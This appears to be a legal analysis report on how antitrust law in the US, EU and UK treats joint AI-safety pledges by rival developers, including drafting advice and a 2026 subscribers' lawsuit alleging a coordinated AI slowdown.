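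The Foreign Trade Antitrust Improvements Act of 1982 generally bars claims about purely foreign trade unless the conduct has a direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable effect on U.S. domestic commerce, U.S. import trade or an American exporter's business, and that effect gives rise to the claim. In *F. Hoffmann-La Roche v. Empagran* (2004), which arose from a worldwide vitamin cartel, the Supreme Court held that foreign buyers could not sue under the Sherman Act over foreign losses that were independent of the cartel's effect on Americans. An American hospital can therefore have a claim over an agreement even when a foreign hospital with independent losses does not.

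### Several governments in one room

A company making a pledge at a summit has a harder time saying which body it is asking, and what that body could do, than a company lobbying Congress. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed to the Seoul Declaration, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). China and the United Arab Emirates were not among them, although three of the companies that signed the safety commitments are based in those two countries. Britain and South Korea could announce those companies' promises but could not make them binding under Chinese or Emirati law.

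A request to a government with limited power can still be a petition. South Korea cannot adopt a treaty by itself, but it can propose one, so a joint letter asking it to propose a treaty would seek something within its power. A pledge that is addressed to everyone at the summit and names no official act is harder to treat as a petition. The companies could argue that they were trying to persuade all the governments there not to regulate, but they would need evidence that at least one of them was considering rules.

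That evidence may be hard to find for the United States. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) notes that Washington endorsed the governments' declaration in New Delhi, and suggests that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global governance of AI. A company could hardly claim that its promise in New Delhi was meant to keep Washington from accepting binding international rules, since Washington already opposed them.

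### Europe without a Noerr doctrine

EU competition law has no separate immunity for petitioning, and usually doesn't need one. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that have the object or effect of restricting competition and may affect trade between member states. A joint letter asking the European Commission to propose a law normally doesn't restrict competition by itself. The companies would risk violating Article 101 if they used the letter to conceal a private agreement restricting competition, or compared launch dates at the drafting meetings.

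Official encouragement is not a defense under Article 101. In *Consorzio Industrie Fiammiferi* (2003), a case about Italian match makers, the EU's Court of Justice held that companies escape liability only if national law requires the conduct or leaves them no room to compete. The Commission took the same approach that year when it fined French farmers' and slaughterers' federations for agreeing on minimum beef prices and limits on imports during the "mad cow" crisis. The agriculture minister had pressed them to reach a deal, but this only reduced their fines.

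The Commission has accepted at least one joint promise that an industry made to avoid legislation. In 1998 the European carmakers' association promised to reduce average carbon dioxide emissions from new cars to 140 grams per kilometer by 2008. The Commission, which had negotiated the target, concluded that the deal did not break the competition rules, partly because the target was an average and each company could decide how much to cut its own emissions and how to do it. The carmakers missed the target, and the EU replaced it with a binding law in 2009.

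In 2021, by contrast, the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. For AI developers, the two cases suggest that a shared safety goal is acceptable if each company may reach or exceed it in its own way, but that agreeing not to exceed a set level of safety is legally risky. Companies that restrict competition can try to justify it under Article 101(3), but they must show that consumers get a fair share of the benefits and that the restriction is indispensable.

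British law is similar. Section 2 of the Competition Act 1998 prohibits agreements that restrict competition in the United Kingdom, and section 60A generally requires British courts to rule consistently with EU decisions made before 2021, though it allows departures. Schedule 3 to the Act contains two exclusions that matter for AI pledges. One covers agreements to the extent that companies make them to comply with a legal requirement. The other lets a minister exclude an agreement by order for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". A minister who wanted developers to delay their models together could make such an order, but appearing with them at a summit would not exclude their agreement.

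### One promise in three places

Suppose three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, ask a government to create a testing office. They also promise to hold back every new model for 60 days after telling that government what the model can do. Each finishes a model on 1 March and, because of the promise, releases it worldwide on 30 April.

| Where they make the promise | Request for a testing office | 60-day delay |
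|---|---|---|
| Washington | Immune | Probably not immune; American customers can sue |
| Seoul | Immune in the Fifth Circuit; probably immune elsewhere, but unsettled; US agencies would not challenge it | Same American claims; Korean competition law may apply to sales in Korea |
| European Commission, Brussels | Same as Seoul under US law; normally no breach of Article 101 | Same American claims; Article 101 may apply to sales in the EU |

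A hospital in Chicago that spends an extra $40,000 because it has to wait has the same claim in all three cases. If it proves that the agreement unreasonably restrained trade, it can recover $120,000, three times its loss. A hospital in Busan with the same loss probably cannot recover under American law, wherever the companies made the promise, because its loss comes from the delay in Korea.

The answer changes if the EU passes a law that forbids anyone to sell a new model there until 60 days after notifying the Commission. The law would then cause the delay in Europe, so the companies would not be liable for that delay, even if they had lobbied for the law together. The law would not excuse an agreement to delay the American release too, because the companies could obey it and still sell in Chicago on 1 March. If Birch decided by itself that a single worldwide launch was cheaper, the Chicago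 hospital would still have to wait, but it would have no agreement to challenge.

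## Preparing a joint pledge that keeps its protection

Most of the legal risk in a joint pledge comes from choices companies make while drafting it, so a company should involve its lawyer before rivals exchange the first draft. Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar, the three hypothetical developers, abandon their earlier release rule and start again with a pledge about testing models for biological-weapons risks. Alder's lawyer must settle what the companies will ask for and what each will promise, then keep their later dealings within those limits.

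### The request, and where to put it

The drafter should begin with the request to government. Three rivals can easily agree on a general appeal for action on AI safety, and it doesn't tie them to a bill that may fail. A specific request takes longer to negotiate, but a court can see who had the power to grant it. In June 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that Trump's executive order should go further and require testing for several serious risks, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). If rivals made that request together, they would plainly be petitioning. A request is too vague if no official could grant or refuse it. The September 2026 accord has this problem, because its signers wrote only that codifying their steps may make sense.

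The request should then go into its own document. Three rivals are safer with separate documents, because a court doesn't have to sort one text sentence by sentence, and a developer that supports the law can sign the request without joining any promise. Companies do have a good reason to prefer a single text, since officials are more likely to listen to an industry that is already doing something. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) put his legislative proposals and Anthropic's voluntary actions under separate headings of one essay, which is enough for a company writing alone. Separate documents achieve little if a phrase such as "until Congress acts, we will" links them, and they won't necessarily keep the request out of evidence in a lawsuit over the promises.

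### What each company promises

Joint drafting lets outsiders compare the three companies' commitments and notice who falls short, because all three use the same words. But a shared text also makes it easy to prove an agreement. Alder's lawyer should therefore have Alder's own managers and safety staff choose its commitments, record their reasons and send the result to the government without first showing it to Birch or Cedar. Officials can still publish the three companies' commitments side by side.

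A company acting alone can make a strict commitment. Amodei announced in the same November essay that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. If Anthropic made that decision by itself, Section 1 does not apply to it, however long the delay.

The clearest warning sign is a promise that depends on what rivals do. Felstead quotes an essay in which Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner". Such a statement from one company is not an agreement, although a plaintiff might call it an invitation. If Alder, Birch and Cedar all signed a pledge with the same condition, one document would contain both the invitation and the acceptance.

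A promise can also start out as one company's policy and later require a rival's consent. OpenAI's charter includes a commitment to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does. Felstead points out that merely stopping might be unilateral, but that OpenAI would presumably need the other developer's agreement to assist it. A lawyer reviewing Alder's commitments should look for any that Alder would need a rival's cooperation to carry out.

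### What rivals tell each other

Forbidding all contact between the companies' technical staff would be the safest antitrust rule, but it could leave Birch unaware of a dangerous flaw that Alder has already found in a similar model. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes a real example of excessive caution. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, wanted to address distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's. The forum's executive director testified that, because of antitrust concerns, members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it.

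A better rule lets technical staff exchange descriptions of flaws, test methods and fixes, but not launch dates, prices, customer plans or computing capacity. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) recommends more legal protection for sharing data that companies have aggregated, anonymized or held back for long enough. These precautions help less in an industry with few competitors. Suppose the three companies publish only the average time they took to fix a failed model, which was 40 days. If Alder took 20 days, it can work out that Birch and Cedar took 100 between them. If Cedar has told reporters that it took 30, Alder also knows that Birch took 70.

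If a shared draft includes a release date, this step has already failed. Alder's lawyer should object in writing, stop the draft from reaching Alder's product managers and ask for a new version without the date. She should keep the original, since deleting it would look worse than having received it and could be unlawful if a lawsuit is likely. Enforcers have said they are watching for this kind of exchange. In April 2026 Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, warned AI companies about "information-sharing and collaboration", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

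### Who sees the audit results

If the companies hire outside auditors, as the signers of the September 2026 accord promised, they must decide who will read the reports. Sending every report to every company would spread safety lessons fastest, but it would also reveal Alder's plans to Birch. Showing each report only to the company that paid for it would keep those plans private, but the other companies wouldn't learn about flaws they may share.

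Alder could instead have its auditor send the full report to Alder's board committee and, if Alder chooses, to a government office. Birch and Cedar would get only a technical description of the flaw, without the model's name, its overall scores or the time Alder needs for repairs. Alder should also decide which of its employees may read what Birch and Cedar send. The arrangement fails if Birch's test results reach the person who sets Alder's launch dates.

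Using one auditor for all three companies would be cheaper and would make the results easier to compare. But the auditor would then know every company's schedule, and if it told Alder that "Cedar won't be ready before autumn," the damage would be the same as if Cedar had called Alder itself. The auditor's contract should forbid such remarks.

### Records, and the months after signing

During negotiations, Alder's lawyer should keep a short log of each term, noting the date, who proposed it, who was present and anything an official offered in return. Without the log, Alder would have to rely on memory, and after the September accord company leaders and the White House gave different accounts of who had written it. A record that an agency offered to drop a rule in exchange for the promise would help Alder considerably. Some lawyers prefer fewer notes because a plaintiff may obtain them. Entries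 such as "the group agreed" are a bad sign, because they omit who proposed the term and describe an agreement, which a plaintiff needs to prove.

After the signing, the lawyer should review Alder's conduct on a fixed schedule and whenever Alder postpones a model. Scheduled reviews catch gradual changes, such as meetings about test methods that come to include launch plans. A review at each postponement takes more of the engineers' time but produces evidence while people still remember their reasons. Alder should write down why it is waiting and whether it would wait even if Birch launched tomorrow. If the only reason anyone can give is "the pledge", Alder is probably carrying out an agreement and should get advice before continuing the delay.

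### One clause in three versions

At the first drafting meeting, Cedar proposes a joint ban on releasing powerful models until every company has passed the test. Alder's lawyer suggests separate promises or a request to Congress instead.

| Wording | Likely legal status | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| "No signatory releases a model above a set capability until all have passed the test." | Probably not immune; a court might apply the per se rule | Each company can repair a failed model without losing customers to the other two |
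| "Alder will test each new model before release." Birch and Cedar make their own promises. | Probably not a petition, but probably lawful without the immunity | Models are tested, but no company can count on another to wait |
| "We ask Congress to require the test." | Immune | No change until Congress acts; a law could then bind every developer |

Suppose Alder and Birch pass on 1 March and Cedar passes on 10 May. Under the joint ban, Alder and Birch must keep finished, tested models off the market for ten weeks. Customers who lose money in the meantime could sue the companies, because no government required the delay. The wording also lets Cedar keep its competitors' models off the market by putting off its own test.

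The companies might defend the ban as an ancillary restraint, a limit reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint project. *Competitor Collaborations in the Age of AI* (Naranjo, Satia and Pfeiffer, 2026) analyzes how that doctrine applies to AI partnerships. The defense would be hard to use here, since the companies can develop and run a common test without holding back models that have passed it.

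The separate promises remove that delay. Birch can launch on 1 March, and Cedar has to decide whether to hurry. Even if a court found that the companies had agreed to test, the agreement would probably survive antitrust review. As drafted, though, Alder promises only to test its models, so it could still release one that fails. Alder can correct this by promising not to release a model that fails, which adds little antitrust risk if Alder decides on it alone. The joint ban is dangerous because it ties one company's release to another's, which a company's strict promise about its own models does not do.

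The request to Congress is legally the safest version, but it does the least in the short run because nobody has to test anything while Congress considers it. If Congress agrees, the test could also apply to Dogwood, the smaller rival that never joined the pledge, and the law would cause any delay. Alder's best course is probably to join the request and make its own strict promise in a separate document.

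### The loss of mutual assurance

Safety advocates can fairly object that this advice removes the main reason for making a pledge together. Suppose the test takes six weeks, and a developer that skips it can win $40 million of business from the others. Alder may be willing to test if Birch and Cedar do, but not if it expects to lose customers to them. Felstead quotes Amanda Askell and her coauthors, who describe the race to cut corners on safety as a collective action problem, in which all the developers would be better off cooperating but each believes defecting is in its own interest.

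The joint ban addresses this fear directly, which is also why it is legally risky. Felstead observes that commitment, notification, verification and penalties for defection might make a pause work, but would also prove that competitors had an agreement and what its terms were. If a lawyer removes these features to protect the company, the rivals lose much of their reason to trust one another.

Felstead also cites the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which called on developers to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. That is some evidence that appeals alone do not work, but it does not show what happens when each developer makes its own specific promise and publishes proof of keeping it. Published audit results would let Alder see whether Birch had tested, without either company owing the other anything. This would reassure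 Alder about the past, but Birch could still change its policy before the next model.

A law can supply the missing assurance. Felstead argues that if Congress required developers to stop at defined capability thresholds, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because companies that obey a binding law are not conspiring. A bipartisan bill described in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* combines outside verification with a civil penalty of $1 million per violation. But if skipping a test counted as a single violation, a developer that stood to gain $40 million by skipping it might pay the penalty, and its rivals would have little more assurance than before.

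### An exemption or agency guidance

A specific exemption could supply the assurance without making the test compulsory. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) surveyed possible legislation and guidance. The Just Security article shares its authors with a legislative proposal developed the same year through the Law Reform Institute. In March 2026, Felstead suggested amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act to permit temporary, reviewable limits on output in response to a particular danger. In June, Latta offered the House *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, which would protect exchanges of information for coordinating delays.

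The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Schiff and Banks, 2026), a Senate bill introduced in July, would go further and protect the agreements themselves. It would let companies jointly delay or limit the development or release of AI if their "exclusive purpose" is to reduce listed security risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. Before they start, the companies would have to give the Justice Department written notice of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction, but they would not need its approval.

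Cedar's joint ban would need rewriting to qualify, because "a set capability" does not identify a listed risk. Even then, the companies would have to prove in court that they had acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of their conduct served another purpose. An email welcoming the delay because it would spare Cedar a difficult summer could ruin that defense. The Attorney General could also seek to stop a delay that was likely to increase the listed risks overall. The Just Security article, whose writers advised the bill's sponsors, argues that these safeguards make abuse highly unlikely. But the safeguards would also worry a cautious lawyer, because a company might have to go through much of a lawsuit before it could establish its defense.

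The companies' own request for a broader exemption has met strong resistance. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse". FTC Chairman Ferguson has also criticized companies for seeking regulation and an exemption together, though Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports that he was giving his personal opinion. Alder may still ask for both regulation and an exemption with full immunity, but the combination is likely to draw an enforcer's attention to everything else the three companies do together.

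Many antitrust specialists would prefer guidance from the agencies. American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges* explains that the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) asked the agencies to include safe harbors for work on AI safety. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) reported that most of the experts it had consulted opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts and did not say how many had answered, so this is only a rough indication of opinion in the field. One expert argued that agencies can amend or withdraw outdated guidance more easily than Congress can repair a statute. Another warned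 that industries have often used safety to justify anticompetitive standards.

Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing procedures already leave developers more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. One of them, the Justice Department's business review, often takes months, according to Just Security, which is too slow for an urgent flaw. Just Security also notes that federal guidance does not bind private plaintiffs or protect companies from state-law claims. Guidance could still make Alder's lawyer much more comfortable with shared test methods and carefully limited audit reports, which are probably lawful anyway. But it could not protect the companies from a customer who sues for triple damages over the joint ban, so companies that want the mutual assurance of such a ban need Congress to act.

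## Raising the defense in court, with the subscribers' suit of September 2026

The subscribers' suit, *Buist v. Anthropic, PBC*, could give a court its first chance to apply Noerr-Pennington immunity to rival AI developers. It is case number 3:26-cv-10693 in the federal court for the Northern District of California (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). The four plaintiffs, who are in Florida and California (Law360, *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*), pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They bring one claim, under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, for themselves and other paying subscribers nationwide. They want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

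By early October the subscribers had served all four defendants, but none had responded. OpenAI's response was due on 14 October and the others' on 15 October, although parties in this court can agree to extend these deadlines without asking a judge. The first case conference, before Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins, is scheduled for 23 December. A magistrate judge can dismiss or try a civil case only if all the parties consent, so a district judge may take over. The court appears not to have ruled on the immunity yet, and anyone relying on the case should check the docket for motions first.

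### The essay of 12 September and the replies

The subscribers say the companies made their agreement in public. On the morning of 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he argued that developers need to make their models more capable less quickly, and asked for "industry-wide coordination" on limits to AI progress. According to the complaint, he also wrote that coordination would let companies slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage", a phrase useful to antitrust plaintiffs.

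Elon Musk reposted the proposal within about an hour and wrote "Dario is right." OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said his company would take the first step in Amodei's plan. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the essay the right path forward and connected it to an industry standards body he had proposed two months earlier. Two days later, Levine reports, Altman said that AI ought to advance less quickly than it could.

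The complaint also alleges that company representatives had been meeting regularly, and less publicly, in a working group since July. On 15 September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. But Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, found no internal documents, confidential witnesses or minutes in the complaint, only executives' public statements and press reports.

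Apart from the immunity issue, the subscribers still have to prove that the statements and meetings amounted to an agreement. This looks hardest to prove against SpaceXAI, because Lehane reportedly spoke only of the other three companies.

Most antitrust plaintiffs complain that a price went up, but these subscribers complain that the price stayed the same while the product improved more slowly than it would have under competition. They call the difference a "quality-adjusted overcharge". They argue that subscribers pay partly for a steady supply of better models, so a slower supply is worth less.

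The subscribers concede that the alleged agreement's effect has not yet shown up in any product, since the agreement dates from September and companies take months to develop a model. They say the agreement has already changed the companies' incentives to invest and to release models. That may be enough to seek an injunction, but the concession is a bigger problem for damages, which require an actual loss.

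### Pleading around the immunity

The subscribers have tried to keep lobbying out of the dispute. Huamani reports that they do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, or to their seeking an antitrust exemption. They also accept that a single company may slow down for safety reasons. They object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026).

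Stan notes that the complaint does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. This is probably wise, because sincere concerns would not make a private slowdown immune, and attacking the companies' sincerity would draw the subscribers into an argument about the sham exception that they do not need to win.

The disclaimer helps the subscribers, but a judge would look at what their claim depends on. A plaintiff who says he doesn't object to lobbying will still lose if lobbying is all he relies on. One way to test the complaint is to cross out every sentence in which a company asked officials to act and see whether the rest still alleges an agreement to slow down.

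In the essay's most troublesome sentence, Amodei wrote that it would help if the government mediated "or at least enable[d]" talks between the companies, and that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The subscribers answer that no such waiver exists, that Congress has passed no exemption and that no agency ordered the companies to slow down. These points defeat any defense based on official permission or compulsion, but they do not answer the argument that the essay was a petition.

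### The essay as a petition, and Altman's refusal to wait

The companies' best argument, which no party appears to have made in court yet, is that Amodei was asking the government to act. Only officials could grant a waiver, and *Noerr* protects publicity meant to influence the government through public opinion as well as letters addressed to it. If the essay was a petition, Musk, Altman and Hassabis were endorsing a petition, which rivals may do together. The companies could add that Amodei treated a waiver as necessary, so he was not proposing that anyone hold the sensitive talks without one.

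The request was also unlikely to succeed. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, and Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. Neither reaction weakens the immunity, because people may petition officials who are likely to refuse.

But in the essay, Amodei asked his competitors to coordinate as well as asking the government for a waiver, and the request to the government does not protect the request to competitors. He also wrote that officials would not need to take part in the talks. Even if officials had granted everything he asked for, the companies would have decided for themselves how much to slow down. *Sanders v. Brown* binds this court, but it protected a settlement negotiated with a state, so it is little help to the companies.

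The subscribers' best reply comes from Altman, who welcomed federal safety requirements but wrote that OpenAI did not need to "wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" before starting "the work of providing this confidence". Stan dates the statement to 14 September, the day before Lehane confirmed that the companies were already working together. The subscribers have pleaded the sequence as evidence of intent. In this report's analysis, it would also help them against the immunity. Under *Trial Lawyers*, a restraint is the companies' own if it would harm customers even without government action, and Altman said that the work would go ahead whether or not the government acted.

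It is less clear that the work Altman meant was a slowdown. "Providing this confidence" could refer to outside testing or published safety reports, which OpenAI could arrange by itself without delaying a model. He was also speaking only for OpenAI. The subscribers would have to connect this statement to his other remark, that progress should be slower, and to whatever the working group was doing.

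The table applies the immunity to each act in the complaint. These are assessments by analogy, and no court has ruled on them.

| Alleged act | Best case for immunity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| July statement signed by executives | Strong if this is "Pacing the Frontier", which asks for US government support | The subscribers may still offer it as evidence |
| Working group, from July | Good for meetings that planned requests to officials | None for talks about how fast each company would develop models |
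| Amodei's essay, 12 September | Strong for the request for mediation and a waiver | Weak for the invitation to competitors |
| Replies by Musk, Altman and Hassabis, 12 September | Fair, as support for Amodei's request | Altman also committed OpenAI to a first step |
| Altman's statement about not waiting, 14 September | Some, because he welcomed federal requirements | He said that work could start without the government |
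| Lehane's confirmation, 15 September | Little, since he described work among the companies | It does not reveal what the work was |

The subscribers have a weaker argument than the companies about the essay, but a stronger one about any joint slowdown that followed it. So the outcome may depend on the working group, which the public knows very little about.

### When a judge decides, and who must prove what

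Defendants usually first raise the immunity in a motion to dismiss. At that stage the judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides whether they describe a violation. The judge can normally read all of a document that the complaint quotes at length. The companies could therefore rely on the full text of Amodei's essay, including the request for a waiver, before anyone gathers evidence.

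The Ninth Circuit uses a three-step test for the immunity, which it restated in *B&G Foods North America v. Embry* (2022). A court asks whether the lawsuit burdens petitioning, whether the conduct at issue is protected petitioning, and whether it can read the statute in a way that avoids the burden. The immunity applies only if all three answers are yes. The Supreme Court already read the Sherman Act that way in *Noerr*, so most of the argument in the subscribers' suit would be about the second step.

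The Ninth Circuit also has a stricter pleading rule for suits that attack petitioning. In *Franchise Realty v. San Francisco Local Joint Executive Board* (1976), a McDonald's subsidiary had sued unions and a restaurant association over their opposition to its building permits. The court required more specific allegations than usual because the mere existence of such a suit can deter people from petitioning. It repeated the rule in *Boone v. Redevelopment Agency of San Jose* (1988) and required specific allegations showing that the immunity did not apply. The gap between this rule and the ordinary one has probably narrowed since 2007, when the Supreme Court's decision in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* required more factual detail in all antitrust conspiracy complaints.

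The subscribers could argue that the stricter rule does not apply to their suit, because they are challenging a private agreement. The companies would point out that the alleged agreement consists largely of an essay requesting a waiver and three public replies. A judge might well apply the rule at least to the public statements.

A requirement to plead specific facts would hurt the subscribers most on the working group. The company representatives who began meeting in July might have been setting the pace of AI development or drafting a letter to Congress. The subscribers can quote the public statements word for word, but those are the acts most likely to be protected. They have no details about the meetings, which are the least likely to be protected. They could fix this by alleging, for example, that three named companies agreed on 20 August to release nothing new before January, but they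 would need a source. If the judge dismisses the complaint as too vague, the subscribers will probably get a chance to rewrite it.

If the suit survives, the two sides exchange documents and question witnesses. The subscribers must prove an agreement, an unreasonable restraint and a loss. The companies must generally show that the conduct they want to protect was petitioning. If they do, and the subscribers then claim the petitioning was a sham, the subscribers must prove that too.

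After this stage the companies can ask for summary judgment, which lets the judge decide the immunity without a trial if the important facts are not in dispute. Otherwise a jury decides what happened, and the judge instructs it on which conduct the law protects. A mistake in those instructions can overturn a verdict. The small coal company in *Pennington* lost its verdict because of a mistake in the instruction on lobbying.

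### Protected lobbying as evidence

Under footnote 3 of *Pennington*, a judge may admit lobbying that is immune from liability as evidence of the "purpose and character" of other dealings, unless it is unduly prejudicial. The Supreme Court took this rule from *FTC v. Cement Institute* (1948), a case about cement makers' prices. The rule applies to events both before and after those dealings.

Footnote 3 applies only when there are other dealings to explain. A lobbying letter can help a jury understand what rivals meant by an agreement, but it cannot take the place of the agreement. If the subscribers prove only that four companies asked for the same waiver, the footnote does not help them.

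The complaint already uses one document in this way, citing the July statement for its acknowledgment that companies faced "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. If this is "Pacing the Frontier", the statement was mainly a request for government help and cannot itself violate the Sherman Act. But that pressure explains rather well why a company that wanted to slow down would want its competitors to slow down too. A judge could let the jury consider the phrase as evidence of that motive and instruct jurors not to hold the request itself against anyone.

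The waiver request is a harder case. According to Stan, the subscribers cite it to show "consciousness of antitrust risk", reasoning that the companies would not have discussed a waiver unless they knew they were coordinating. But a careful company may ask for a waiver because the law is unclear. Civil plaintiffs also do not have to prove that a defendant knew it was breaking Section 1, so the request would prove little that the subscribers need, though jurors could easily mistake it for a confession.

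A broader objection is that if a request for an exemption could prove guilt, lawyers would tell their clients never to ask for one, and companies would have a reason to act first and keep quiet. A judge would have good grounds to exclude the request or strictly limit its use as evidence. Altman's statement that OpenAI need not wait is different because there he was describing what his company would do, not asking for anything.

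The companies might also try to withhold lobbying papers from the subscribers before trial. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), a dispute over California's ban on same-sex marriage, the Ninth Circuit let a campaign withhold some internal messages about strategy from its opponents. AI companies could claim similar protection for drafts of a request to Congress, but they would have much more difficulty claiming it for a message telling a competitor when a company's next model would be ready.

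### No immediate appeal

Some immunities spare a defendant with a good defense from going through a trial, as the word "immunity" suggests. Qualified immunity is meant to protect officials in this way, so a police officer who loses that claim on a legal question can usually appeal at once.

In the Ninth Circuit, Noerr-Pennington immunity protects defendants from liability but not from being sued, so they have no right to an immediate appeal when the trial judge rejects the defense. The leading decision is *Nunag-Tanedo v. East Baton Rouge Parish School Board* (2013), a suit by teachers recruited from the Philippines to work in Louisiana schools. The Fifth Circuit had reached the same conclusion in *Acoustic Systems v. Wenger* (2000).

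The one realistic way around this is for the trial judge to certify a legal question for early appeal and for the Ninth Circuit to agree to hear it. The judge can certify a question if it controls the case, reasonable judges could disagree about it, and an early answer might end the litigation sooner. One question that might qualify is whether an essay can be a petition when its author also invites competitors to coordinate. The judge could not certify the question of whether the working group discussed launch dates, because that is a question of fact.

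The subscribers are in a better position. If the judge dismisses their entire case, they can appeal immediately.

### What the defense is worth

Suppose 10 million people pay $20 a month, and an unlawful agreement makes their subscriptions worth 2% less for six months. Each subscriber loses 40 cents a month, or $2.40 in total. The group's damages come to $24 million, which the court would triple to $72 million. These figures are invented, and the 2% would be very hard to prove because an economist would have to estimate the quality of models the companies never released.

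The judge has not yet allowed the subscribers to represent anyone else. If the four had to proceed alone, their combined loss on these figures would be $9.60, and they could recover $28.80. The companies could therefore make the suit nearly worthless to the plaintiffs' lawyers either by winning on the immunity or by preventing class certification.

Each defendant in an antitrust conspiracy is liable for the whole judgment, however small its share of the sales. The Supreme Court held in *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981) that a defendant who pays cannot make the others contribute. SpaceXAI could therefore owe all $72 million, even if most of the subscribers had bought ChatGPT.

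The lack of an immediate appeal affects how much the companies would pay to settle. Suppose they lose the motion to dismiss but believe they have a 70% chance of eventually winning, and that continuing the case to the end would cost $30 million in legal fees. The 30% chance of losing $72 million adds an expected $21.6 million, bringing the expected cost of continuing to $51.6 million. They would then have reason to settle for $35 million, even though they would probably have won. An early ruling in their favor would save them nearly all of this money.

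A partial win would also help the defendants. If the judge held that the essay and the replies were immune but let the claim about the working group continue, the subscribers would have to show how much of the 2% came from the meetings. They could not attribute a company's slowdown to the meetings if it would have slowed down anyway after reading Amodei's essay.

The subscribers could also run into this problem with events since they sued. OpenAI halted a model's rollout in late September, and Anthropic announced in November that it had delayed training its next one. The subscribers may point to both as signs that the alleged agreement was working. OpenAI can answer that the model raised safety concerns, and Anthropic can answer that it decided on its own to delay training so it could improve security and alignment. Neither company needs the immunity to make these arguments, because the alleged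 agreement did not cause a delay if the company would have waited regardless of what its competitors did.

### The accord signed 11 days later

On 29 September, 11 days after the subscribers sued, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX joined Meta and Nvidia in signing the White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. The subscribers allege that the companies had already made their agreement on 12 September. Section 1 forbids the agreement itself, so a later document could not make it lawful, even with the President's signature.

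The companies also cannot use the accord to blame slower progress on a government act, because it contains no reported limit on how fast they may develop or release models. If subscribers received a worse product in October, the accord's requirements did not cause it.

The accord could nevertheless help the companies explain the working group. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could argue that their representatives met over the summer to prepare for the White House's August talks on AI regulation, which would make at least some of the meetings part of an effort to influence officials. Agendas and early drafts of the accord would be good evidence. This is again analysis. Because the final text contains nothing about pace, however, the companies could not easily explain a discussion of pace as work on it.

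The companies would probably have to wait until summary judgment to use this argument, after they had paid for much of the litigation. When ruling on a motion to dismiss, a judge mostly stays within the complaint, which the subscribers filed before the accord existed. The judge could take notice that the companies had signed the accord but could not use it to decide what their representatives had talked about in July.

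The subscribers could ask to add the accord to their complaint as a later event. They would be most interested in the signers' promise to keep meeting about safety standards, because it gives the competitors regular occasions to talk. The promise alone doesn't prove a slowdown, and the judge might see the White House meetings as a reason to believe the companies' account of their earlier meetings. But the promise would support the request for an injunction, which depends on what the companies are likely to do next.

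The judge would have to word such an injunction carefully. A ban on discussing AI safety together would stop the four companies from preparing joint requests to Congress, and the Supreme Court threw out a similar ban on the railroads' publicity in *Noerr*. If the order only forbade them to agree on when to train or release models, they could still prepare those requests, meet under the accord, and ask for the waiver together. Each would have to set its own schedule until the government granted the waiver.
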